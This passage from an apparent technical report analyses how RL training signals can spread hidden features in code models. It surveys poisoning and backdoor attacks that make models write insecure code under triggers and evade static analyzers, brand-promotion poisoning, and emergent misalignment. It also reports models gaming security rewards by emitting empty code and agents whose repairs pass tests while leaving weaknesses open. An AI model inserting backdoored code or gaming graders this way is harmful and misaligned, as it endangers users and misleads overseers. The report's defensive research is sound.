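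Both methods could help an attacker. If the bonus is a separate reward, scaling it separately enlarges it in every group, including those with failures. The developer can still keep it small with a low weight, because Liu, Dong and colleagues apply weights after scaling. But a bonus hidden inside a grader that also scores correctness has no separate weight. In an all-pass group, that grader's scores differ only by the bonus, so the bonus gets the grader's full weight.

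Liu, Dong and colleagues also recommend counting an easy reward only when the rollout has earned a more important one, which keeps a model from collecting the easy reward and neglecting the task. A hidden bonus given only to passing functions already meets that condition. The surest protection is still to reward only the verdict the graders agree on, because a group in which every rollout passes then produces no training signal.

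### Features that ride along

The import can also spread when no grader rewards it, because it gets the same advantage as the function it appears in. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem that covers even irrelevant filler. *TACO* (2026) notes that training also penalizes a sound step if a later one makes the answer wrong.

As the earlier formula showed, the import's gains and losses cancel on average if functions with and without it pass equally often. Chance still affects single groups, but its effects accumulate slowly. After 10,000 random steps of equal size, the typical distance from the starting point is about 100 steps. If the steps also average a twentieth of a step in one direction, that bias alone adds up to 500 steps. A small, steady correlation therefore matters much more in a long training run than a large coincidence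 in one group.

The correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the import helps. Suppose the model tends to check for malformed dates in the same functions where it uses outside libraries, and the check raises the pass rate from 80 to 90 percent. Training then reinforces both the check and the use of the library. Telling which one matters requires functions that have one without the other, and a group of eight may contain none.

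As the check spreads to functions without the import, pass rates even out and the import stops becoming more common. It stays as common as it has become unless something else pulls the model back, such as a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The timing is the reverse of the hidden bonus's. A correlation with success affects training while the model still fails some of the time, and has no effect in groups where everything passes.

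Length can create another correlation. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the original GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, so it reinforces each token of a short passing rollout more than each token of a long one. Training could therefore favor a library that shortened passing functions but not failing ones, even at equal pass rates. Their variant removes this averaging as well.

Training would still reinforce an import in a passing function to some extent even if it assigned credit more precisely. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* weights each token by how sensitive it is to changes in the context, but whether training reinforces or discourages the token still depends on the grader's verdict on the whole rollout. Blagoev and colleagues consider a reliable reward for every token impractical because it would require a model that already performs the task well.

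### Rewards that carry no information

*Checking the Checkers* recounts a 2025 experiment in which Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. This was surprising because random rewards should teach a model nothing in particular if unrelated features average out.

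Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and even the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on problems from a 2025 competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on MATH-500 and again found clear gains for the Qwen model but little benefit or some harm for a Llama model. A version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions gained only slightly.

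One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the randomly rewarded model's gains to memorized problems, based on its internal activity. On a newer benchmark, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper suggests that the model may simply have adapted to the expected answer format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that the original experiment left out the model's usual instruction to put its final answer in a box, which could have lowered the baseline score.

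Another possible explanation is clipping, which limits how far training can raise or lower a token's probability before the model generates new rollouts. With the 20 percent limit in *DAPO*'s example, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while a token at 90 percent can rise to 100. Clipping may therefore favor what the model already tends to write, even when the rewards are random. Qwen tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to help with math. Other researchers have calculated that the effect is too small to account for the gains, and *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open. Clipping also has no effect if training makes only one update per batch of rollouts, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

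*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random rewards can strengthen a useful behavior if the starting model can already produce it from what the prompt contains. In one experiment, two starting models trained on the same rollouts with the same random rewards but changed by different amounts.

These results weaken the claim that unrewarded features average out, at least for habits a model already has. A model might import a common library more often over a run where nothing favors it. An attacker would still need a bonus or a correlation to promote an obscure library that the model almost never imports. The results also complicate detection, because a developer who sees a habit grow during training can't conclude that a reward favored it. The developer would need to compare the run with a clean one from the same starting model.

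### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces one such habit to its source. The company's publicly used models had increasingly used metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar. Since that model's launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

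The creatures became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explained some of the difference. To check whether training also contributed, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited. The designers wanted to reward a playful style, but the reward happened to favor one way of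 being playful.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of creatures increased in those outputs, they increased by nearly the same proportion in outputs without the instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, although it does not report repeating the training without the reward as a control.

The habit also persisted after OpenAI removed its source. OpenAI had trained later models to imitate some of the model's own outputs, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in that data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures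 more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid them in Codex, its coding tool.

This was an accident. One reward consistently favored the words, so the case resembles a hidden bonus more than a feature reinforced only because it appeared alongside rewarded behavior. OpenAI doesn't name its training algorithm or give the size of the reward difference, so the case isn't evidence that dividing by the standard deviation amplified that difference. It does show that a preference in one of many rewards can change how a widely used model writes, even if the preference doesn't appear in every dataset.

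Ordinary training could give an attacker some of the same help. If a supplier rewarded an import in a few environments, it might spread to others, and the developer could carry it into the next model by reusing successful rollouts, even after the environments were gone. This spread would be a drawback for a backdoor, because the behavior could start to appear without its trigger and expose the attack.

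Goblins were also unusually easy to notice. Users and employees reported the habit because the word was strange, though OpenAI says it didn't show up as a drop in test scores or a spike in a training metric. The company could then search for the word. Even so, about four months passed between the first investigation and the removal of the personality. If a model imported a plausible arithmetic library, users would probably not complain, and investigators would have no particular word to search for.

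## Insecure code that passes functional tests

A security weakness in code can be easy to overlook because insecure code usually works. Functional tests cover only the inputs that the test writer chose, and a weakness is often something extra that the program does on other inputs.

Suppose the payments function also has to look up one customer's total in a database. A simple version pastes the customer's name between single quotation marks in the text of the database query. A name like O'Brien causes an error, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and the rest as part of the query. A hostile user can exploit this by entering a longer "name" that ends in a working instruction, and may then be able to read other customers' payments. Programmers call this weakness SQL injection, after the query language, and the standard remedy is to send the name to the database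 separately from the query. The safe and unsafe versions return the same totals for names without apostrophes, so both pass tests that use only such names.

A test with O'Brien would catch this function, but other weaknesses don't change the tested result for any input. If a program encrypts a file in the outdated ECB mode and then decrypts it, it recovers the original, so a round-trip test passes. But ECB encrypts identical blocks of data the same way, which reveals patterns in the file. Likewise, a program that doesn't verify a server's identity receives the same data as one that does, until someone impersonates the server. More inputs of the same kind won't reveal such weaknesses, so someone has to check the security property itself.

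### How often unpoisoned models write insecure code

Unpoisoned models also write insecure code, so finding it in a model's output doesn't show that someone poisoned the model. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for insecure code in the output of seven agent frameworks, which let a language model edit files and run programs. All seven used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each framework received 150 Python tasks, either to write a secure version of insecure code or to repair a known vulnerability. This produced 1,030 usable results.

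The researchers checked the results at four levels. The code first had to parse and then pass the available functional checks. A static analyzer then searched it for known weakness patterns, and a scoring rule estimated how exploitable it was, mainly by looking for outside input that could reach a dangerous operation. The last two levels flagged 252 of the results that had passed the first two, and manual review confirmed 170 of these as insecure.

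The confirmed cases make up 16.5 percent of all 1,030 results. The share among code that passed the functional checks is at least as high, since the total includes any results that failed them. But the figure isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure code in general, because every task concerned security and the researchers chose many of them to find particular kinds of failure. The reviewers also looked only at flagged code, so they would have missed any weakness that both tools missed.

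In 82 cases, the agent left out a protection the task required, most often by keeping a dangerous operation that was already in the code. In 52 it introduced a new weakness, and in 36 it added a defense an attacker could get around. In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a system command from outside input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The repair passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

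Reviews by the same model did little to help. In most of the confirmed cases from frameworks that divide work among several roles, one role was a reviewer, and it rarely flagged the weakness. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of weakness, and these accounted for 107 of the 170 cases. The frameworks shared a model and nearly identical task descriptions, so Bai and colleagues can't tell which caused the overlap. Redundant graders that run on one model with similar instructions could miss the same weaknesses for either reason.

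Newer models also leave weaknesses that a single test misses. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 security repairs in C and C++ programs. Each task came with one input that crashed the program. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped that crash in 97.2 percent of the tasks. The researchers then used fuzzing to find other inputs that triggered the same weakness, and only 81.7 percent of the agent's repairs withstood them all. In 15.5 percent of the tasks, the repair passed the original test but left the weakness open to another input.

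The benchmark scores security and function together. A repaired program must withstand the inputs that crashed the original, give the same output on harmless inputs as a manually checked repair, and pass the project's unit tests. The best of the 11 agents solved 59.2 percent of the tasks. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1 percent of tasks but solved only 45.3 percent. These tasks are harder than most because Shen and colleagues chose weaknesses whose cause lies away from the point where the program crashes, and agents often just added a check at that point. Manual review found that 7.1 percent of the Codex repairs that passed the full validation still left the cause partly unfixed.

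A poison can go unnoticed against a baseline of this size, partly because each insecure function would look like an ordinary mistake. A small rise in the rate is also hard to detect. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 16 percent of the time and a poisoned one 20 percent. If a developer compares 100 outputs from each model, chance alone produces a difference of about 5 points or more in roughly a third of such comparisons. Detecting the rise four times in five would take about 1,400 outputs from each model.

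### Attacks on code models

Deliberate poisoning can push the rate of insecure code far above the baseline. In *You Autocomplete Me*, an early demonstration, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked models that suggest code as a programmer types. They trained GPT-2 on 2,800 popular code repositories and, for each of three weaknesses, added 800 files with insecure choices.

The attack raised ECB from 0 to 100 percent of the model's top suggestions for an encryption mode in the test files. An obsolete version of the SSL security protocol rose from 2.2 to 90.5 percent of top suggestions, and a dangerously low setting for password-based encryption rose from 0.6 to 77.4 percent. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The programmer's actual choice was among the model's top five suggestions 92.7 percent of the time before the attack and at least 92.6 percent afterward. In a second autocompleter,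 Pythia, the attack never made ECB the top suggestion.

Schuster and colleagues also targeted single projects by pairing the insecure choice with text that appears in most of a project's files. This text served as the trigger, so the attacker didn't have to insert one at the time of use. ECB became the top suggestion in 49.5 percent of the targeted files, but also in 22 percent of other files.

These results are dated, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the task was to complete a line. Some later attacks aimed to make the poisoned files harder to spot. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, TrojanPuzzle, as stealthier than its predecessors but difficult to trigger.

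Attacks have since worked on much larger models that write whole functions. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) poisoned a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The trigger is a formatting style, which many programmers' editors apply automatically, so the victim again supplies it. This attacker controls all of the fine-tuning and then publishes the finished model. The researchers first trained the model on about 100,000 real scripts to recognize formatting styles, then on 13,638 to 32,706 examples for each weakness, about half of them poisoned.

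The table gives the percentage of outputs that a static analyzer flagged as insecure. The last column gives the poisoned model's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks. The original model scored 85.4 on it.

| What the insecure code does | Trigger: original model | Trigger: poisoned model | No trigger: original model | No trigger: poisoned model | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
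| Fails to check its input | 1.9 | 94.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 80.0 |
| Lets users reach files outside the permitted folder | 15.7 | 87.6 | 29.3 | 12.8 | 80.5 |
| Lets users' text run as a system command | 16.9 | 93.0 | 18.1 | 24.4 | 79.9 |
| Puts users' text unfiltered into a web page | 15.6 | 94.1 | 20.9 | 17.7 | 82.9 |
| Puts users' text into a database query | 10.4 | 67.2 | 19.1 | 25.3 | 73.8 |

For two of the five weaknesses, the poisoned model wrote less insecure code than the original when the trigger was absent. A developer testing for those weaknesses without the trigger would therefore have preferred the poisoned model. Asking for secure code in the prompt made almost no difference when the trigger was present.

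The attack reduced ordinary performance. Tran and colleagues summarize the loss as less than 5 percent, but their detailed results show drops of 2.5 to 11.6 points on HumanEval and 6.1 to 9.8 points on a second benchmark, MBPP. A developer who compared the model with the original could have noticed these drops. The attack was less effective on 1,000 randomly chosen real scripts, where the trigger produced the first weakness in 46.8 percent of outputs and the database weakness in 1 percent.

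Code models that design computer chips are vulnerable too. *SafeTune* (2026) reports attack success rates of 94 and 96 percent for two models with 13 and 14 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on a mix of clean and sabotaged designs.

An attacker who can only contribute data can't poison half of the training set, but the poisoned share may matter less than the number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that this number was the main factor in whether fine-tuning installed a backdoor, even when the amount of clean data varied. The behaviors tested were compliance with harmful requests and a switch of language, so the result may not hold for insecure code. Guo and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share.

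Ordinary users may be able to influence a model's coding habits through feedback on its answers. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), poisoned feedback made a model more likely to choose code that doesn't verify a server's identity. When the model chose between a secure and an insecure version, its rate of insecure choices rose to 53 percent, while its score on a general knowledge test stayed at about 70 percent. Random choice would give 50 percent, so the model lost any preference for the secure version but barely favored the insecure one.

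All these attacks taught the model through examples or preferences, so they don't show that insecure code would spread when graders reward only working code. To spread that way, insecure code would need some link to the reward, as the import had, such as a higher pass rate.

Secure and insecure code could differ in pass rates even without an attacker. Shen and colleagues found that some repairs had security checks so broad that they rejected valid inputs, although overly narrow checks were more common. A function with an overly broad check fails tests that it might pass with no check at all. If insecure versions passed more often for this reason, training would favor them.

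An attack on a finished model can also produce insecure code that passes functional tests. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, altered the bug reports given to program-repair agents. In the most successful case, 91 percent of the patches that passed the tests contained the planted vulnerability, compared with less than 20 percent for earlier methods. The researchers did not poison training, so they did not test what a model would learn.

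### Whether the poison would give itself away

Training a model on insecure code can change how it behaves outside programming, and this change might alert a developer. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security weaknesses. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, sometimes producing arguments that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

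A tester who asked the poisoned model general questions might therefore find a problem that functional tests of its code had missed. But in a control experiment, a model trained on the same kind of insecure code didn't become misaligned when the user in the examples requested that code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The harmful behavior may depend on examples in which the assistant appears to deceive the user. A poison that resembles honest mistakes, or that teaches a preference for a working library, might not produce it.

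The number of training examples also matters. Betley and colleagues saw less misalignment when they trained on 500 unique examples instead of 6,000. Guo and colleagues needed only 200 poisoned prompts to install their backdoor, though they used a different kind of training and targeted a different behavior. A poison might therefore be large enough to work but too small to noticeably change the model's general behavior.

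A trigger can hide the misalignment along with the insecure code. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. The model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1 percent of the time without it.

Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect by reinforcement learning in reasoning models, so it isn't limited to imitation. However, further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behavior. Later training could therefore erase this warning sign before anyone tested for it, while the insecure coding habit might survive. When Tran and colleagues retrained a smaller poisoned model on 8,000 secure scripts, the rate of insecure code under the trigger fell by at most 12 percentage points and stayed at 60 percent or more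 for every weakness.

Searching for the insecure code itself is more direct than waiting for side effects. CodeScan, a tool by Yan and colleagues, gives a model the beginnings of many ordinary programs and adds the same candidate next token to each. It repeats this with one token after another and looks for code structures that recur across different programs. A language model then checks whether a recurring structure contains a particular weakness. The method doesn't require the trigger, and in tests on 117 models it distinguished poisoned models from clean ones with more than 97 percent accuracy.

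CodeScan compares structure because the same weakness may appear with different variable and file names in a poisoned model's output. BAIT, an earlier scanner that looks for consistent wording, recovered the attacker's code in only 42.9 percent of 84 poisoned models, even when the researchers gave it the first token. But CodeScan's users must name the kinds of weakness to look for and supply suitable programs for each. An attacker who chose a weakness missing from that list could escape the scan.

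## Static analyzers as extra graders

A developer worried about insecure code can add a static analyzer to the graders. The analyzer searches a program's text for known weaknesses without running the program, so it can flag code that passes every test. In the payments example, it might flag the version that looks up one customer's total by pasting the customer's name into a database query.

### How an analyzer reaches a verdict

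The simplest rules match patterns. Bandit, a free analyzer for Python, flags risky constructs such as weak encryption and `eval`, which runs text as code. Pattern matching is less useful for catching a name pasted together from pieces of text, because joining text is harmless in most programs.

Data-flow analysis tracks where the text comes from and where it goes. It treats some places as sources of untrusted input, such as a web form, and some operations as sinks, such as a database query. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built an analyzer that looks for any path that can carry a value from a source to a sink without passing a safeguard. The customer's name follows such a path. If the program sends the name to the database separately from the query, the analyzer counts that as a safeguard and reports nothing.

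No analyzer can be right about every program. Suppose a function runs a dangerous query only after a long calculation ends. To determine whether the query ever runs, an analyzer would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Designers therefore have to choose between reporting every possible path, which rejects much sound code, and reporting only clear cases, which misses many weaknesses. Yao and colleagues lean toward reporting too much.

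Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, measured both kinds of error by hand on 42 Python programs written by one small model. Half of the programs were vulnerable. The last two detectors in the table are general language models that they asked to look for vulnerabilities.

| Detector | Vulnerable programs caught (of 21) | Sound programs flagged (of 21) |
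|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

The sample is small, but no detector came close to separating the vulnerable programs from the others. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, raised no false alarms but missed 19 of the 21 vulnerable programs. Llama flagged every program, vulnerable or not.

Static analyzers miss some weaknesses because they have no rule for them. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL found no instances of six of the weakness types it was meant to look for, and that it had no rule for three of the six. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used CodeGuru, an Amazon analyzer with 131 documented detectors for Python. The standard public catalog lists 943 types of software weakness. When they ran CodeGuru on 8,005 Python samples from a database of known vulnerabilities,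 it confirmed only 24 percent as vulnerable. Some of the others may have been dangerous only in combination with code outside the sample.

### Vetoes and penalties

The analyzer's findings can enter the reward as a veto, where any finding sets the reward to zero, or as a penalty, which reduces it. Liu, Diwan and colleagues used a veto when they trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO. The model learned to give answers without code, which always counted as "secure". They then gave the full reward on these tasks only to answers that contained code and had no findings. A refusal without code earned 0.8, because the model should refuse some requests and a refusal is better than vulnerable code.

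Yao and colleagues instead used a weighted average of the share of unit tests passed and a score of 1 if their analyzer found nothing. They compared this reward with each component alone. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 85 database tasks, as percentages of tasks.

| Reward used in training | Passes all tests | No weakness found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65 | 88 | 59 |
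| Tests only | 87 | 6 | 4 |
| Analyzer only | 64 | 100 | 64 |
| Tests and analyzer | 86 | 100 | 86 |

The attacks on code models described earlier didn't show whether insecure code would spread when graders reward only working code. In Yao and colleagues' work it did, with no attacker present. They don't explain why, but pasting values into a query may be the easier way to get the right rows. The effect was smaller on a broader set of tasks covering many weaknesses, where the share of clean programs from the same model fell from 39 to 35 percent.

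The 100 percent in the last row calls for some caution because the same analyzer supplied the reward and measured security. The result shows that the model learned to satisfy that analyzer, but an independent tool might have found weaknesses that the analyzer missed.

*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) is a much smaller experiment with a similar design. Its reward is 60 percent for function and 40 percent for a clean report from Bandit. Because the 1.3-billion-parameter model solved almost nothing at first, Sijwali and Saha gave partial credit. The function score is 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 if it also runs without errors, 0.6 if it also prints something, and more for each test passed. They tested four versions of the model on 20 programming problems. The best version wrote valid Python for 60 percent of the problems and passed at least one test on only one problem. Bandit found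 no security issues in any version's output, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the security term makes code safer.

It does reveal a flaw in the reward. In one version, every output counted as secure, though only 15 percent were valid Python. A program that doesn't parse earns 0.4 for its clean report, while one that runs and prints a wrong answer earns 0.36 if Bandit's findings reduce its security term to zero. Training would favor the first program, even though the second is much closer to a useful one.

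GRPO magnifies a small analyzer penalty, as it would a hidden bonus, in groups where every function passes its tests. This helps against real weaknesses but also enlarges the effect of false alarms. If the analyzer wrongly flags a sound way of calling another program, training will strongly discourage that approach in these groups.

### A learned reward in place of rules

Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, argue that analyzers are unsuited to training. Analyzers detect only certain weaknesses and support only certain languages, and running them on the thousands of rollouts from each training step is slow. Many also need a complete program that compiles, but training tasks often ask for a single function.

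Liu, Diwan and colleagues traced most of the delay to restarting the analyzer for each answer. They checked thousands of answers in less than a minute by packing many into one request, so speed is a weaker objection than it seems. The need to compile is a problem mainly in languages such as C and C++. Limited coverage is harder to fix because someone has to write each missing rule.

Wu and colleagues replaced the rules with an 8-billion-parameter language model. They first trained it to imitate GPT-4.1's explanations of why code samples were or weren't vulnerable, then rewarded it for correct verdicts. When they run the model, they tell it which weakness to look for. Averaged over four benchmarks, it caught 81 percent of vulnerable samples, and 59 percent of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. On a measure combining the two figures, it scored 67.9, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3. If half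 the samples were vulnerable, those averages imply that it also flagged about 55 percent of sound code.

They used this reward to train three coding models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 24,000 tasks in five languages. A language model had written each task to provoke one of 24 types of weakness. The tasks had no unit tests, so the reward measured function indirectly, by how closely an answer matched the original model's answer in length and structure. By their formula, a secure answer of similar length scores between 6 and 8 points, an insecure one scores 2, and an empty answer in the right format scores −3. This prevents the model from writing nothing, but an answer can resemble the original and still not work.

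The gains were modest. For the largest Qwen model, the share of secure answers rose from 47.6 to 54.0 percent, while the functionality score fell from 57.3 to 56.3. A combined measure, which gives credit for functionality only if the answer is secure, rose from 32.5 to 35.8. The other two models gained 2.0 and 3.5 points on this measure. Two earlier methods, which trained on fixed examples rather than new rollouts, lowered the combined measure for all three models.

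Still, 46 percent of the trained model's answers were insecure. The reward model's limits are also harder to inspect than those of a list of rules. Because the reward model checks for the weakness assigned to the task, an answer that avoids that weakness but contains another might earn the full reward.

### Three ways to get a clean report

An analyzer adds its verdict to φ, the checked features, so a weakness that matches one of its rules now affects the reward. The attacker's arithmetic library still has no effect on the reward, because importing a working library matches no rule about insecure code.

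A model can avoid a finding about the pasted name in three ways. It can send the name separately, which fixes the weakness. It can leave out the customer lookup. Or it can keep the weakness in a form that the analyzer's rules don't recognize. If the lookup is tested, leaving it out will fail, but a real fix and an unrecognized weakness earn the same reward.

Models leave things out when nothing stops them. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only clean reports in an early experiment, the model learned to write empty code or comments. Dai and colleagues found the same habit in models using four methods for writing safer code, none of which uses reinforcement learning. Among answers that went from working but insecure to secure but broken, the model had removed the risky code in 60 to 92 percent of cases, depending on the method.

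There is less evidence that models move toward weaknesses a tool can't recognize. One of the four methods, PromSec, rewrites the prompt until an analyzer such as Bandit reports no findings. On one set of tasks, it improved two models' security scores according to Bandit but lowered them according to Bearer. This is what one would expect if the code had stopped matching Bandit's rules without becoming safer, but Bearer's false alarms could also explain it. In Sijwali and Saha's experiment, a crude search for suspicious text found more matches in the best version's output, while Bandit still found none. They attribute the increase to longer and more varied programs.

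None of these studies shows a model learning to disguise a weakness through reward training. One reason may be that training can reinforce only what the model already writes. Sending values separately is common in public code, so a model will produce that fix far more often than an unusual form of the weakness. The model Yao and colleagues trained did learn the standard fix. A developer could watch for disguised weaknesses by keeping one analyzer out of the reward and checking whether the number of its findings falls along with that of the analyzer in the reward.

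An attacker can change what the model writes. If the attacker supplies correct functions that contain a weakness no grader detects, those functions earn the same reward as safe ones.

### Poisoned code that detectors pass

In *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) poisoned the files used to train code completion models. Their attack, CODEBREAKER, made the models write vulnerable code that got past five widely used static analyzers, as well as detectors based on language models, including GPT-4.

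The study shows that code that passes an analyzer can still contain weaknesses, even of the kinds the analyzer has rules for. Like the earlier attacks on code models, this attack relied on imitation, so the study doesn't show that reward training would spread such code.

Newer work hasn't closed this gap before deployment. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL, as well as a detector based on a language model and methods that look for clusters in a model's internal representations. None reliably identified the poisoned examples.

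Their own tool, CodeTracer, tries to trace a bad completion reported by a user back to the poisoned training files. A language model first describes the unsafe behavior. The tool then retrieves the 500 training files most similar to the reported code, and the language model decides which of them contain the same behavior. In tests with 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, CodeTracer missed at most 1 percent of the poisoned files from three versions of CODEBREAKER. Removing the files it identified and retraining cut the success rate of the attacks tested to 3 percent or less. In one test, against a simpler attack, it also flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones, so a person would still have to review the results.

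Tracing costs about 33 cents per report, but someone must first recognize that a completion is vulnerable, and the analyzers that passed the code won't help with that. Gao and colleagues also studied only training files and left agents to future work. After reward training, a developer would have to search starter files and recorded rollouts.

### Stronger checks and the good code they reject

Several analyzers together catch known weaknesses that only some of them have rules for. Their strengths differ. CodeQL found the fewest weaknesses in the Python code that Dai and colleagues studied, but *LLM-CSEC* (2025) reports that CodeQL found 37 types of weakness in C and C++ code from ten language models, while Snyk Code found only 10.

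Combining analyzers also increases false alarms. In the 42 programs checked by hand, the three analyzers together must have caught between 9 and 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs and rejected between 6 and 8 of the 21 sound ones, depending on how much their findings overlapped. On a larger benchmark, GPT-4o solved 60 percent of the tasks, but only 38 percent with code that passed all three analyzers. If the reward required passing all three, more than a third of its working solutions would have lost it, including some that were in fact vulnerable.

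Fuzzing catches crashes and memory errors, including those that no rule describes. It exposed many of the incomplete security repairs discussed earlier. It rejects little good code, because each finding comes with an input that makes the program fail, but it can wrongly reject code that is meant to fail on some inputs. For example, a payments function that stops at a malformed date may be correct, and counting every stop as a fault would train the model to skip bad records silently. Fuzzing also misses weaknesses that never cause a failure, such as outdated encryption.

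An allowlist of approved interfaces can prevent a whole type of weakness. If the only permitted database function takes a fixed query and a separate list of values, a customer's name can't become part of the query, however the rest of the program is written. But the allowlist also rejects safe programs that need something the interface doesn't offer. For example, most databases don't let a program pass table names separately from the query, so the rule would reject a function that safely chooses its table at run time from a short fixed list.

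Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee for any property the developer can state exactly, such as "no part of the customer's name ever becomes part of the query's instructions". The model submits a proof along with the function, and a small program checks every step. A valid proof covers every possible input, so a function with the weakness fails the check even if the weakness is disguised. This holds only if the stated property captures what the developer meant and the database library behaves as the proof assumes.

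The check can reject a large share of sound functions, because it rejects every one for which the model can't find a proof. Results from a type checker, a much weaker tool, give a rough idea of how this might change with training. A type checker verifies that a program never mixes incompatible kinds of data, such as text and numbers. Yao and colleagues used one called MyPy, which also flagged missing type labels. It rejected about 82 percent of the working programs their 7-billion-parameter model wrote at first, but only 7 percent after training with MyPy in the reward. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 59 to 67 percent over the same training. Proofs of security properties are far harder to write, so the share of sound functions rejected would probably start higher and take longer to fall.

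A proof also covers only the property being proved. The payments function could have a valid proof that its database query is safe and still contain the attacker's import.

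## Models trained to favor a product, library or source

The import in the payments function is an example of what researchers call content injection. The poisoned model still answers well, but its answer mentions or uses something the attacker wants to promote, such as a brand, a library or a website. The promoted item may even be one an honest programmer could reasonably choose, and the attacker changes only how often the model chooses it.

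A preference for a product, library or source, like the earlier one for a library on an approved list, is the purest case of an unchecked behavior. It shows only across many programs, whereas a better analyzer could find insecure code by reading a single program.

### Brand names in the training data

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early demonstration, trained models to promote McDonald's. The researchers replaced the answers in 1 to 10 percent of the training examples with answers that a language model had written to include the brand name. They then trained three OPT models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, to imitate the examples. On about 15,000 new questions, models trained on more poisoned examples mentioned the brand more often, and the larger models were more susceptible. With at most 5 percent of the examples poisoned, the newer Llama-2-7B was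 more resistant than both the original Llama-7B and the largest OPT model.

An invented brand affected the model even more than McDonald's did. The model also gave a fixed web link in answer to different questions, presenting it as a video, a recipe or an album to suit each one.

Measured quality hardly changed. GPT-4 gave the poisoned training answers an average of 7.95 out of 10, compared with 8.07 for clean ones. A general-knowledge test also showed no loss, but the clean model scored only 25.4 percent on its four-choice questions, about what guessing would give, so the score had little room to fall. Some answers were plainly worse. When asked for Sweden's most famous companies, a poisoned model listed McDonald's first.

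In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied preference learning, in which a model trains on pairs of answers and learns to favor the one marked as better. They altered 3 percent of the pairs so that the answer marked as better mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and added a trigger to the prompts. Across the 22 models they trained, the trigger raised mentions by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, averaged over the four targets.

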